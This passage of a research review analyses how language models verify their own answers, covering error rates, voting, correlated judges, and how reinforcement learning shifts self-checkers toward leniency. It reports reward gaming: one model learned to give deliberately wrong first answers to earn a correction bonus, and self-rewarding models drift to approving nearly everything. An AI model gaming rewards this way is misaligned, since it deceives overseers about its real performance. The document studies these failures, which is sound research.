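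Steering the verifier the same way on every solution trades one error for the other. The VerifySteer method avoids this by using a small classifier to predict from the verifier's activations whether each solution is right. It steers the verifier towards leniency if the solution looks right and towards strictness if it looks wrong, and doesn't steer in uncertain cases. On Hard2Verify, the verifier FARE-20B found the first error in 37.3% of wrong solutions with this method, up from 28.5%, and accepted 81.0% of right solutions, up from 76.2%.

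VerifySteer therefore improves discrimination without retraining the verifier, but it needs labeled examples to train the classifier and calculate the directions. It also needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models through an API rarely provide.

### Training on both kinds of revision

Yang and colleagues found no prompt or set of examples that raised both the confidence level and the critique score, so they turned to fine-tuning. Their method gives the model a question and an earlier answer, whereas ordinary fine-tuning gives it only the question. The model learns to keep the earlier answer when it is right and replace it when it is wrong. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B on BoolQ.

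| Training examples | Accuracy before revision | Accuracy after revision | Confidence level | Critique score | e+ + e− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.6% | 63.8% | 75.8% | 42.8% | 81% |
| Only right earlier answers | 53.8% | 53.8% | 99.1% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Only wrong earlier answers | 58.8% | 41.5% | 1.3% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Both | 62.4% | 74.0% | 83.7% | 57.8% | 59% |

When the training examples contained only correct earlier answers, the model learned to keep nearly every answer, and when they contained only wrong ones, it learned to change nearly every answer. In both cases, it could fit its training data perfectly without checking whether an answer was right. Training on both kinds required the model to tell right answers from wrong ones, and d′, which measures how well it does this, rose from 0.52 with ordinary fine-tuning to 1.18.

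The gain was less clear on the other two sets. On GSM8k, the confidence level rose from 75.2% to 89.9%, but the critique score rose only from 17.7% to 18.4%. On MMLU, the confidence level rose from 70.3% to 85.5%, but the critique score fell from 28.6% to 24.0%. On all three sets, accuracy after revision was still higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Votes

A model can also check the same answer several times. The share of "yes" verdicts serves as a score, and a voting rule is a cutoff on that score. Majority voting accepts an answer if more than half of the verdicts are "yes". A stricter rule rejects it if any verdict is "no".

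Suppose a single check has an e+ of 40% and an e− of 3%, and three checks make independent errors. If any objection is enough to reject, a wrong answer passes only when all three checks accept it, so e+ is 0.4³, or 6.4%. A right answer also has to pass all three, so e− is 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7%. Under majority voting, a wrong answer passes when at least two checks accept it:

e+ = 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35.2%

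The same calculation for wrongly rejecting a right answer gives an e− of 0.3%.

Both rules improve discrimination in this example because each independent check adds information. A single check has a d′ of 2.1, compared with 2.9 for the any-objection rule and 3.2 for majority voting. *Odds Law* (2026) explains the gain from the any-objection rule. Acceptance by one check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.97/0.40, or about 2.4, so acceptance by all three independent checks, which the any-objection rule requires, multiplies them by about 14. Acceptance under majority voting multiplies the odds by only 2.8.

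Majority voting does little about false acceptances, and it makes them more common if a single check misses an error more than half the time. If a single check accepts 60% of wrong answers, a majority of three independent checks accepts 64.8%. Results on Hard2Verify fit this pattern. When Zhou and colleagues took the most common of eight verdicts from Qwen3-8B, the share of wrong solutions in which it found the first error rose only from 18.0% to 18.8%, while the share of right solutions it accepted rose from 78.6% to 92.1%.

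### Correlated errors

Repeated checks by the same model are far from independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked models to judge the same items repeatedly, mostly by choosing the better of two responses. On one benchmark, the correlation between a model's errors across repeated judgments was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Increasing the number of votes from one to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

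They predicted these results by letting the chance of a correct verdict vary from item to item, following a beta distribution whose spread depends on the correlation. Their median prediction error was less than one percentage point on each of two benchmarks, compared with eight to nine points when they assumed independence. The table applies the same model to the example above, assuming that the correlation is equal for right and wrong answers.

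| Correlation | Any objection, e+ | Any objection, e− | Majority, e+ | Majority, e− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 8.7% | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.21 | 12.8% | 7.2% | 37.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 29.3% | 4.4% | 39.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.95 | 38.2% | 3.2% | 40.0% | 3.0% |

At a correlation of 0.70, majority voting is almost the same as a single check. The any-objection rule still reduces false acceptances, but d′ rises only from 2.1 to 2.3, so the rule now mostly shifts the balance toward rejection. Adding more votes can't solve this, because correlated votes add little independent information. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much the share of correct votes varies by chance. The formula implies that at a correlation of ρ, any number of votes is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones, or about 1.4 at 0.70.

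Using different models helps, but less than expected. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge outperformed the whole panel because the weaker judges' votes were largely redundant and diluted the best judge's verdicts.

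A panel can also set the number of objections needed for rejection somewhere between one and a majority. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Majority voting caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four models objected caught 30.9%, and rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number. Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback.

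### Pessimistic verification

Huang and colleagues tested the any-objection rule on mathematical proofs. They compared three ways of arranging the checks:

- **Simple:** the model checks the whole proof several times.
- **Vertical:** the model divides the proof into chunks with a maximum number of lines and checks each chunk once. It sees the whole proof each time but judges only one chunk.
- **Progressive:** the model first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. It stops as soon as it finds an error, so it spends few checks on obviously flawed proofs. With three levels, it makes at most seven checks.

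On a set of 300 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, the performance of majority voting barely changed as the number of checks increased, while simple pessimistic verification kept improving. On the full set of 1,000, progressive verification raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 from 0.768 to 0.833. The true positive rate fell from 0.917 to 0.850, and the true negative rate rose from about 0.66 to 0.816.

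These figures imply that e+ fell from about 34% to 18%, while e− rose from 8% to 15%. Assuming bell curves of equal width, c moved from −0.49 to −0.07 and d′ rose from 1.80 to 1.94. Balanced accuracy rose from about 79% to 83%, but moving the original verifier to a neutral cutoff would have raised it to about 82%. Much of the measured improvement therefore came from the change in lean. The real gain in discrimination may be larger, since many apparent false rejections turned out to be justified.

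The table shows performance and cost per proof on the 300-solution set. The token counts include input tokens, weighted by their lower price.

| Model | Method | Balanced F1 | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One check | 0.78 | 2,976 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | Simple, 12 checks | 0.87 | 35,676 | $0.071 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.85 | 7,147 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One check | 0.52 | 3,089 | $0.001 |
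| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Simple, 12 checks | 0.77 | 40,667 | $0.018 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.79 | 11,680 | $0.005 |

Progressive verification performed about as well as 12 full checks while using 20% to 29% of the tokens. Both methods used tokens more efficiently than having GPT-5-mini reason for longer in a single check.

Correlated errors help explain why 12 checks don't reject most correct proofs. In a single check, GPT-5-mini accepted 92.3% of the correct proofs in this set. If its errors were independent, only 38% of correct proofs would pass all 12 checks, and balanced F1 could not exceed 0.55. The measured value was 0.87, so most correct proofs must pass every check, while a few are rejected repeatedly. The any-objection rule works best when false rejections are correlated in this way and false acceptances are not.

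Weaker models tended to gain more in balanced F1, but they also rejected more correct proofs. Part of their gain comes from the measure, because balanced F1 penalizes the strong optimism these models start with. A user with few correct proofs to lose might still prefer a single check.

Huang and colleagues also tested the methods in self-checking. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote proofs for problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revised them until they passed its own checks. Human graders then scored the six proofs out of 42 points.

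| Method | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 13 | 129,000 |
| Simple, 12 checks | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Progressive, up to 15 checks | 22 | 985,000 |

The comparison is small, and one problem accounts for seven of the nine points that progressive verification added. The score on another problem fell from six to four with both methods. On 12 harder contest problems, with three trials per setting, accuracy rose over successive rounds of revision, even though the model sometimes changed a correct solution into a wrong one. Progressive verification was again more efficient.

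### Closer reading

More recent work suggests that checking a proof in parts can help where repeated checks of the whole proof do not. Barkallah and colleagues had a model rewrite each proof as short modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and then check each module separately. They compared this with repeated checks of the original proof, and in both cases counted an error as found if any run flagged it.

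On Hard2Verify, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the modular version wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. In 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs.

The clearest difference came from 16 AI-written proofs of research-level problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. When GPT-5.5 checked the original proofs once, it found 54% of the errors. Further checks added almost nothing, apparently because the model kept missing the same ones. Checking the modules found 66% in one run and 71% after several. In a single run, about three-quarters of the flags were correct with either method, so the modular check found more errors without raising the share of false flags. With only 24 errors, the 12-point difference between single runs is about three errors.

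## Does reinforcement learning on final answers make the self-checker more accepting?

In the most detailed experiments, reinforcement learning on final answers usually made the self-checker more accepting. Yu and colleagues trained small networks with an outcome reward, and most verifiers that had been rejecting many right steps came to reject fewer of them and accept more wrong ones. Many also became worse at telling right steps from wrong ones. There is less evidence for full-size language models. One model with 7 billion parameters became more accepting under one training method but not under another.

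### Training the small networks

Yu and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on easy and hard multiplication and Sudoku problems. The networks had 1, 4 or 16 million parameters. Easy multiplication problems had numbers of up to five digits, and hard ones had six to eight. Easy Sudoku grids had 9 to 35 blanks, and hard ones had 36 to 53. They also tested the networks on larger problems than any in training, with 9 or 10 digits or 54 to 62 blanks.

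In supervised training, some networks learned to mark each step with a single tick or cross. Others learned to label every part of a step separately, and one cross was enough to reject the step.

The next training stage was GRPO, which used eight solutions per question and rewarded only a correct final answer. This reward can also reinforce wrong verdicts, such as a false rejection followed by a successful retry.

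Yu and colleagues changed this procedure in two ways. They removed the credit for proposing steps that were then rejected, so that the network wouldn't learn to propose such steps, but they kept the credit for the verdicts. They also had an oracle stop each run at its first clear error, because the run could no longer reach the right answer. Stopping early shortened training and barely changed the final performance.

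### Error rates before and after

Yu and colleagues compared error rates before and after GRPO in 72 conditions, covering 12 networks, three levels of difficulty and two ways of retrying (only from the same point, or also by going back to earlier steps). The false rejection rate, e−, fell by more than five percentage points in 25 conditions, and in 20 of those the false acceptance rate, e+, rose. They conclude that GRPO mainly trades one error for the other and that the networks learn an "optimistic bias".

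Both rates fell in the other five conditions, all of which involved easy problems.

| Network and method, easy problems | e− before and after | e+ before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 4M multiplication, single label, going back | 8.9% → 1.8% | 58.1% → 27.9% |
| 4M multiplication, several labels, going back | 7.5% → 0.7% | 28.7% → 23.7% |
| 16M multiplication, single label, same point | 8.6% → 1.4% | 11.3% → 7.1% |
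| 16M multiplication, single label, going back | 9.4% → 1.6% | 6.1% → 5.7% |
| 16M Sudoku, several labels, going back | 6.4% → 1.0% | 9.1% → 5.8% |

These exceptions are weak evidence that checking improved. All of these networks got at least 98% of their steps right on easy problems, so each e+ is measured on the small share of steps that were wrong.

The main count is also limited evidence. The 25 conditions come from only eight networks, and 23 of the conditions involve multiplication. Yu and colleagues trained each network once and give no error bars.

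The next table shows the two larger sizes on hard problems, with retries from the same point. The values of d′ (discrimination) and c (lean) are calculated from the published error rates. A fall in c means the verifier became more accepting.

| Network, hard problems | e− | e+ | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16M multiplication, single label | 13.9% → 1.1% | 1.4% → 9.3% | 3.3 → 3.6 | +0.56 → −0.48 |
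| 16M multiplication, several labels | 7.0% → 3.1% | 2.5% → 25.2% | 3.4 → 2.5 | +0.24 → −0.60 |
| 4M multiplication, single label | 23.6% → 1.8% | 2.4% → 55.5% | 2.7 → 2.0 | +0.63 → −1.12 |
| 4M multiplication, several labels | 25.1% → 5.0% | 3.3% → 24.2% | 2.5 → 2.3 | +0.58 → −0.47 |
| 16M Sudoku, single label | 4.3% → 4.3% | 50.5% → 75.8% | 1.7 → 1.0 | −0.86 → −1.21 |
| 16M Sudoku, several labels | 0.1% → 0.1% | 15.4% → 15.9% | 4.1 → 4.1 | −1.04 → −1.05 |
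| 4M Sudoku, single label | 1.9% → 1.4% | 41.3% → 70.0% | 2.3 → 1.7 | −0.93 → −1.36 |
| 4M Sudoku, several labels | 0.2% → 1.8% | 17.3% → 12.8% | 3.8 → 3.2 | −0.97 → −0.48 |

All four multiplication verifiers started out strict and became lenient. The two single-label Sudoku verifiers were already lenient and became more so. Of the two Sudoku verifiers with several labels, the 16M one hardly changed and the 4M one became stricter. Discrimination rose in only one of the eight cases.

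That case is the 16M multiplication network with a single label. Its two error rates added up to 15.3% before GRPO and 10.4% after, and d′ rose slightly. Its lean changed much more, from clearly strict to lenient by about the same amount. The network became more accepting without losing discrimination, but it moved past the neutral point, where each error rate would have been about 3.5%.

The trade was much worse in the 4M single-label network, which nearly stopped rejecting correct steps but went from accepting one wrong step in 42 to accepting more than half of them. In the 16M single-label Sudoku network, e+ rose by 25 points but e− stayed the same. On easy Sudoku, both of that network's error rates rose, e− from 3.3% to 9.5% and e+ from 40.1% to 64.6%.

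The largest changes came on multiplication problems that were longer than any in training. Before GRPO, the 16M single-label network rejected 86.4% of right steps and accepted 1.3% of wrong ones. Afterward, it rejected 39.3% of right steps and accepted 80.3% of wrong ones, so it was more likely to accept a wrong step than a right one (60.7%). It solved fewer than 2% of these problems both before and after GRPO, so the change made almost no difference to its accuracy. But it shows that a tendency to accept steps, learned on shorter problems, can carry over to longer ones where the network's verdicts are worse than chance.

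As described earlier, the network writes different steps after training, which weakens all these comparisons. Yu and colleagues did not have the old and new verifiers judge the same steps. On hard multiplication, the share of correct first attempts rose from 77.6% to 89.9% for the 4M single-label network. The remaining errors may be subtler, which could account for part of the rise in e+.

### A probable copying error

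Part of the published results looks wrong. After GRPO, ten of the 12 error rates given for the 4M multiplication network with a single label exactly match those given for the 1M multiplication network with several labels.

| Difficulty and method | 4M, single label: e+ and e− | 1M, several labels: e+ and e− |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, same point | 22.6%, 1.1% | 22.6%, 1.1% |
| Easy, going back | 27.9%, 1.8% | 27.9%, 1.8% |
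| Hard, same point | 55.5%, 1.8% | 55.5%, 2.3% |
| Hard, going back | 56.6%, 2.3% | 56.6%, 1.7% |
| Larger than in training, same point | 67.5%, 18.6% | 67.5%, 18.6% |
| Larger than in training, going back | 70.5%, 21.5% | 70.5%, 21.5% |

Two networks of different sizes, with different kinds of verdict, are very unlikely to match this closely by chance. The table is easy to misread because it prints each change before the new value, so "53.1 ↑ 55.5" means a rise of 53.1 points to 55.5%. The printed changes agree with each network's own earlier rates, so if someone copied the figures, they did so before calculating the changes.

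The accuracy results suggest that the 1M figures are the wrong ones. After GRPO, checking lowered the 1M network's accuracy on easy multiplication from 53.0% to 49.5%. A verifier that rejected only 1.1% of right steps and caught more than three-quarters of wrong ones should not have lowered accuracy. For the 4M network, checking raised accuracy slightly, as its published rates would suggest. This is only a hint, and rerunning the released code would be a better test.

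The overall pattern holds without these figures. Excluding the 1M network's suspect results, e+ rose in 17 of 22 conditions. Excluding the 4M network's as well, it rose in 13 of 17. However, the most striking example, the 4M network's rise in e+ from 2.4% to 55.5%, should carry little weight until someone has checked it.

### Better answers, but less from checking

GRPO can improve final answers even when it makes the verifier worse, because it also trains the network to solve problems. Yu and colleagues ran each network with its checks switched off and on, which lets us separate the two effects. The table gives accuracy on hard problems, again with retries from the same point.

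| Network, hard problems | Before GRPO, checks off and on | Gain from checks | After GRPO, checks off and on | Gain from checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16M multiplication, single label | 65.2%, 76.7% | +11.5 | 75.2%, 81.1% | +5.9 |
| 16M multiplication, several labels | 65.9%, 76.4% | +10.5 | 76.3%, 77.8% | +1.5 |
| 4M multiplication, single label | 56.9%, 62.2% | +5.3 | 73.6%, 77.0% | +3.4 |
| 4M multiplication, several labels | 43.4%, 47.6% | +4.2 | 63.0%, 64.3% | +1.3 |
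| 16M Sudoku, single label | 50.1%, 53.1% | +3.0 | 51.7%, 58.0% | +6.3 |
| 16M Sudoku, several labels | 46.9%, 57.9% | +11.0 | 46.7%, 60.4% | +13.7 |
| 4M Sudoku, single label | 40.9%, 46.3% | +5.4 | 43.9%, 53.8% | +9.9 |
| 4M Sudoku, several labels | 5.2%, 16.9% | +11.7 | 5.6%, 24.7% | +19.1 |

In multiplication, accuracy rose because the networks became better at solving the problems. Checking added less to accuracy than before, partly because fewer errors were left to fix. It removed 33% of the 16M single-label network's wrong answers before GRPO and 24% afterwards. For the 4M single-label network, the share hardly changed (12% before and 13% after).

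In Sudoku, checking helped more after GRPO, even in the two single-label networks, whose e+ had risen by more than 25 points. The error rates alone can't explain this. They cover only the first attempt at each point, and GRPO may have improved the later ones. The networks retried during training, but Yu and colleagues don't report how often second and third attempts succeeded.

### Why would the reward favor acceptance?

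Rewarding correct final answers made the verifier more accepting, although the retry model described earlier suggests it should become stricter. In that model, attempts are unlimited, so a false rejection does no harm, but an accepted error makes the final answer wrong. Yu and colleagues offer three reasons for the discrepancy.

Their main explanation is that training limits the number of attempts and false rejections use them up, so reducing false rejections earns more reward than keeping the false acceptance rate (e+) low. This fits the results for hard multiplication, where networks that had been rejecting 7% to 25% of correct steps became much more accepting. It also fits the Sudoku networks with several labels, which had almost no false rejections to remove and did not become much more accepting. It doesn't fit the single-label Sudoku networks, which accepted far more wrong steps while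 their false rejection rate (e−) barely changed.

Yu and colleagues tested part of this explanation on a 4M multiplication network that could choose whether to check each step. They replaced each of its verdicts with one from a rule-based checker, then added random errors, keeping e+ at 10%. After 25 rounds of GRPO, the network checked 59.8% of its steps when e− was 10% and none when e− was 40%.

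Skipping the check amounts to accepting every step, so this network effectively became as optimistic as possible. With unlimited attempts, both verifiers would have been worth using, since their error rates add up to only 20% and 50%. The network therefore abandoned a check that could have improved its answers, which is good evidence that false rejections are harmful in this kind of training. But Yu and colleagues did not test the reverse case, with an e− of 10% and an e+ of 40%, so the result can't show which error is more harmful.

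It is also unclear how the limit on attempts could matter so much. In testing, the networks could make up to 64 attempts with checking and 32 steps without it. Before GRPO, the 16M single-label network needed an average of about 1.45 attempts for each accepted step in hard multiplication. At that rate, even a 32-step problem would take only about 46 attempts. If the same limits applied in training, they would mostly affect runs in which the network got stuck repeatedly rejecting a correct step. Repeating GRPO with different limits would test whether the limit is the cause. If it is, a much higher limit should leave the verifier stricter.

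The second explanation is that leniency is easy to learn. Yu and colleagues point out that a network can trade one error for the other by adjusting a few parameters in its output layer, where it chooses between a tick and a cross. Learning to spot errors requires much more. They don't report which parameters changed, but the error rates allow a rough test. If GRPO only moved the cutoff, d′ would stay the same, and the new e− would determine the new e+. The table compares this prediction, which assumes bell curves of equal width, with the actual results for hard multiplication.

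| Network | e+ if only the cutoff moved | Actual e+ |
|---|---|---|
| 16M, single label | 16% | 9.3% |
| 16M, several labels | 6% | 25.2% |
| 4M, single label | 27% | 55.5% |
| 4M, several labels | 19% | 24.2% |

A change of cutoff nearly explains one of the four results. In two others, the networks accepted far more wrong steps than a change of cutoff would produce, although one of these is the network with the suspect figures. So GRPO either made the network worse at spotting errors or left it with errors that were harder to spot. A more direct test would add a constant to the tick's score in the network from before GRPO, choosing the constant so that e− matched its value after GRPO, and then check whether e+ matched too.

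The third explanation is that leniency does less harm when a network solves better, because it proposes fewer wrong steps that could be accepted by mistake. The 16M single-label network got 79.6% of its hard multiplication steps right before GRPO and 85.1% after. With an e+ of 9.3%, it would accept a wrong step on 1.9% of attempts at the old success rate and 1.4% at the new one, a drop of about a quarter.

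This probably contributed in multiplication, but it isn't necessary for the shift. In hard Sudoku, the 16M single-label network's e+ rose by 25 points even though its success rate fell from 88.5% to 85.1%. The 4M single-label network's e+ rose by almost 29 points, while its success rate rose by only about one point.

A model can also check more often while checking more leniently. When checking was optional, GRPO made the 4M and 16M multiplication networks check much more often if Yu and colleagues sampled varied steps during training. With less varied sampling, the 4M network still checked only rarely. The number of checks in a model's reasoning is therefore a poor measure of how many errors those checks catch.

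### A 7-billion-parameter language model

Yu and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to full-size language models. In *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published one of the few before-and-after comparisons that give both error rates. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to solve a problem, judge its own answer, and try again if it judged the answer wrong. The model first learned this from 32,000 examples, about half of which had a wrong first answer.

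Xiong and colleagues then trained the model further using two methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO), both based on whether the final answer was right. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. DPO trains a model on pairs of solutions to make the better one more likely. The table shows their results converted into error rates, with d′ and c calculated from them.

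| Test and training stage | Right answers rejected, e− | Wrong answers accepted, e+ | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, examples only | 7.0% | 52.3% | 1.4 | −0.77 |
| MATH500, after PPO | 1.4% | 52.4% | 2.1 | −1.13 |
| MATH500, after DPO | 8.0% | 49.4% | 1.4 | −0.70 |
| OlympiadBench, examples only | 10.4% | 54.1% | 1.2 | −0.68 |
| OlympiadBench, after PPO | 2.2% | 60.7% | 1.7 | −1.14 |
| OlympiadBench, after DPO | 11.8% | 55.5% | 1.0 | −0.66 |
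| Minerva Math, examples only | 8.3% | 63.9% | 1.0 | −0.87 |
| Minerva Math, after PPO | 5.8% | 67.6% | 1.1 | −1.01 |
| Minerva Math, after DPO | 7.6% | 62.6% | 1.1 | −0.88 |

PPO made the model more accepting on all three tests. On OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, e− fell and e+ rose, as in most of the small multiplication networks. On MATH500, e− fell and e+ stayed the same. However, there were only about 130 wrong answers at each stage, so a real change in e+ of up to 12 points could have gone undetected. Unlike in most of the small networks, d′ also rose after PPO, clearly on two of the tests. DPO barely changed how accepting the model was.

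The model did not become steadily more accepting during PPO. Between 100 and 220 training steps, e+ rose from 43.6% to 52.4% on MATH500 but fell from 66.5% to 60.7% on OlympiadBench. Xiong and colleagues describe PPO as exploring different trade-offs between the two errors while it maximizes final accuracy. They chose the 220-step model as their final one, so the comparison partly reflects when they stopped.

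Their explanation for the shift differs from that of Yu and colleagues. They suggest that correcting a wrong answer is harder for a model than keeping a right one. Catching an error is rewarded only if the next answer is right, so training does little to reinforce looking for errors in a model that rarely fixes them.

The order of the published results on three tests fits this explanation, though three tests are too few to establish a relationship. Before PPO, the model corrected about 38% of the wrong answers it rejected on MATH500, 26% on Minerva Math and 16% on OlympiadBench. Under PPO, e+ rose more on the tests where the model had corrected a smaller share: by 0.1 points on MATH500, 3.7 on Minerva Math and 6.6 on OlympiadBench.

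As in multiplication, most of the gain in final accuracy came from better first answers. On OlympiadBench, PPO raised first-answer accuracy from 35.4% to 41.0%, while the gain from revision fell from 4.0 points to 2.4. The accuracy gap between first and final answers narrowed from about step 100, and the solutions later became shorter. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that training had begun to discourage self-correction.

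They tried to counter this by giving a right final answer 1.5 points instead of 1 if the first answer had been wrong. The model learned to give wrong answers first and then correct them. After 150 training steps, only 18.6% of its first answers on MATH500 were right, compared with 77.6% of its final ones.

### Lean as a side effect of training data

Other experiments by Xiong and colleagues show how easily training data can make a verifier more likely to accept or reject answers. They trained a version of Llama 3 8B on 125,000 solutions with wrong first answers and varied the number of solutions with right first answers.

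| Examples with right first answers | e− | e+ | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 36.4% | 17.6% | 1.28 | +0.29 |
| 125,000 | 27.9% | 24.7% | 1.27 | +0.05 |
| 180,000 | 27.4% | 24.9% | 1.28 | +0.04 |

Increasing the number of right answers from 60,000 to 125,000 made the verifier more accepting, but adding more had almost no effect. The verifier told right answers from wrong ones equally well in all three cases. The choice of examples therefore affects how strict a verifier is before reinforcement learning begins. This matters because strict verifiers, such as the small multiplication networks, have many false rejections for later training to remove.

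Training can also change a model's tendency to accept or reject answers without comparing different verdicts. Xiong and colleagues trained another Llama 3 8B model on pairs of solutions with the same first answer and the same verdict, "wrong", that differed only in whether the second answer was right. In some pairs the first answer was right, so the better solution kept the right answer despite the mistaken verdict. Training on these pairs lowered e− from 36.4% to 25.3% and raised e+ from 23.9% to 34.2%. Pairs with a wrong first answer had a smaller, opposite effect, raising e− to 40.8% and lowering e+ to 22.9%.

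In the first case, d′ stayed at about 1.1 while c fell from +0.18 to −0.13, so almost all of the change was in lean. Both kinds of pair reward a correct final answer, but they shifted the verdicts in opposite directions. The direction of the shift under an outcome-based method can therefore depend on which mistakes its training data contains.

### Other evidence from language models

Measurements from 2026 that give both error rates before and after outcome-reward training are hard to find. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters through GRPO training and found that better problem-solving did not bring better self-verification. Its main verification test reports overall accuracy, which could stay the same while a verifier became much more lenient. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues,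 2025) describes "superficial self-reflection", in which models don't reliably verify their own outputs, as a common problem in models trained with automatically checked rewards. That fits a shift toward acceptance, but it would also fit models that are poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with no change in how readily they accept answers.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R*, compared two rewards for training models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The outcome reward was +1 if the last answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. The other reward gave +1 or −1 for every answer and every verdict. Like the model of Xiong and colleagues, these models stopped as soon as they judged an answer right. Scoring each verdict improved accuracy at the intermediate steps more, while the outcome reward gave stronger models more consistent gains in reasoning. A model can evidently get better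 at reaching right answers without getting equally better at checking them.

Gupta and Joshi report that trained verifiers lose accuracy as the model they check changes during training. This makes it even harder to compare a self-verifier's error rates before and after training.

Comparisons between finished models don't suggest that reinforcement learning always leads to leniency. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both trained with extensive reinforcement learning, were among the least lenient verifiers of the olympiad-level proofs described earlier. But they differ from the more lenient models in many other ways, and their developers may have trained them on much more than final answers.

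Training that rewards correct verdicts can make a model reject more often. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to make a model less inclined to agree with its users. They rewarded it for correctly judging whether statements were true or false. After training, the model called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%.

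## What happens when the model's own verdict is the reward?

If a model's own verdict sets its reward, training can teach the model to approve nearly everything while its answers get worse. An outcome reward limits the shift toward acceptance described above because it rewards a lenient verdict only when the final answer is right. When every "yes" is rewarded, the model can increase its reward either by answering better or by judging more leniently. Researchers have tried to counter this with labeled examples, majority votes and training on rejections alone. So far, using a separate, stronger verifier has produced larger gains.

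### Always-yes collapse

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained Cohere's small model Command R7B to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". Before training, a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. During training, Command R7B wrote responses and then verified them itself by answering each question. A response that passed every item earned the full reward, and one that passed only some items earned partial credit.

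Dash and colleagues measured real progress with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. The model started at 73.9%, but when it trained on its own verdicts without safeguards, its score fell to 55.1% by step 400, even as its measured reward improved. They call this always-yes collapse, because the verifier comes to answer "yes" to almost every item, whether or not the response meets it. They infer the collapse from the rising reward and the falling score. Measuring e+ on a fixed set of responses throughout training would show it directly.

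They give two causes. The first is shared blind spots. The model is most likely to overrate the responses that come most easily to it, and training scores those responses again and again. The second is shared parameters. A separate verifier stays fixed during training, so the model can raise its reward only by writing responses that the verifier already rates highly. When the same weights produce both responses and verdicts, an update can also raise the reward by making the verdicts more lenient, and the reward does not favor better responses over more lenient verdicts.

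Another of their experiments helps separate the two causes. It used a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier, which had the same blind spots but could not become more lenient. After 200 steps, the trained model scored 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. This suggests that the verifier's blind spots limited improvement, while sharing parameters between the model and its verifier caused the fall in score. The comparison isn't exact, because the run that collapsed lasted twice as long.

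But freezing the scorer is not always safer. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that rewarded a model for its own confidence. The model learned to exploit a frozen scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that changed with the model kept working for the full 150 steps. Similar rewards collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

How strongly training pushes the model toward leniency also depends on whether GRPO reinforces the verdicts as well as the responses. If it reinforces only the responses, the verdicts change only because the same weights produce both. If it reinforces both, training directly makes each "yes" that raised the reward more likely.

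### Four safeguards

Dash and colleagues combined four remedies. The simplest is to have the model vote three or eight times on each item, which makes the reward less noisy. Another is to train the model on labeled examples as well, where it earns a reward for matching a known verdict. The known verdicts give it an outside standard, as in the training with true labels that the next section describes.

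Replay adds items from the model's current responses. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes are "yes" and as unsatisfied if at most 37.5% are, and training ignores anything in between. With three votes, an item needs a unanimous "yes" to be labeled satisfied, but is still labeled unsatisfied if it gets one "yes". This guards against false acceptances, but because the labels come from the model itself, they can't correct a mistake it makes in every vote.

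The fourth remedy is a penalty on "yes" verdicts. When the model judges that a response fails at least one item, the penalty lowers the probability of "yes" for every item in that response that received a "yes" vote. If the penalty is too strong, it suppresses correct approvals that the model needs to learn. For example, when a response meets five of six requirements and the verifier judges all six correctly, the penalty still lowers the probability of the five correct "yes" verdicts. The penalty also does not apply to any response that the verifier wrongly passes on every item, so it could not reverse a complete collapse.

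| Safeguards | IFEval after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before training | 73.9% |
| Labeled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Labeled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.6% |
| Labeled examples and replay, three votes | 76.3% |
| Labeled examples and replay, eight votes | 77.0% |

Each change after the first training run added less than one point. With 541 prompts, the standard error of a single score near 75% is almost two points, so the order of the rows could be partly due to chance. All the runs included labeled examples, so they don't show whether the other remedies would work without those examples. The runs were also too short to show whether the safeguards would have kept working until step 400.

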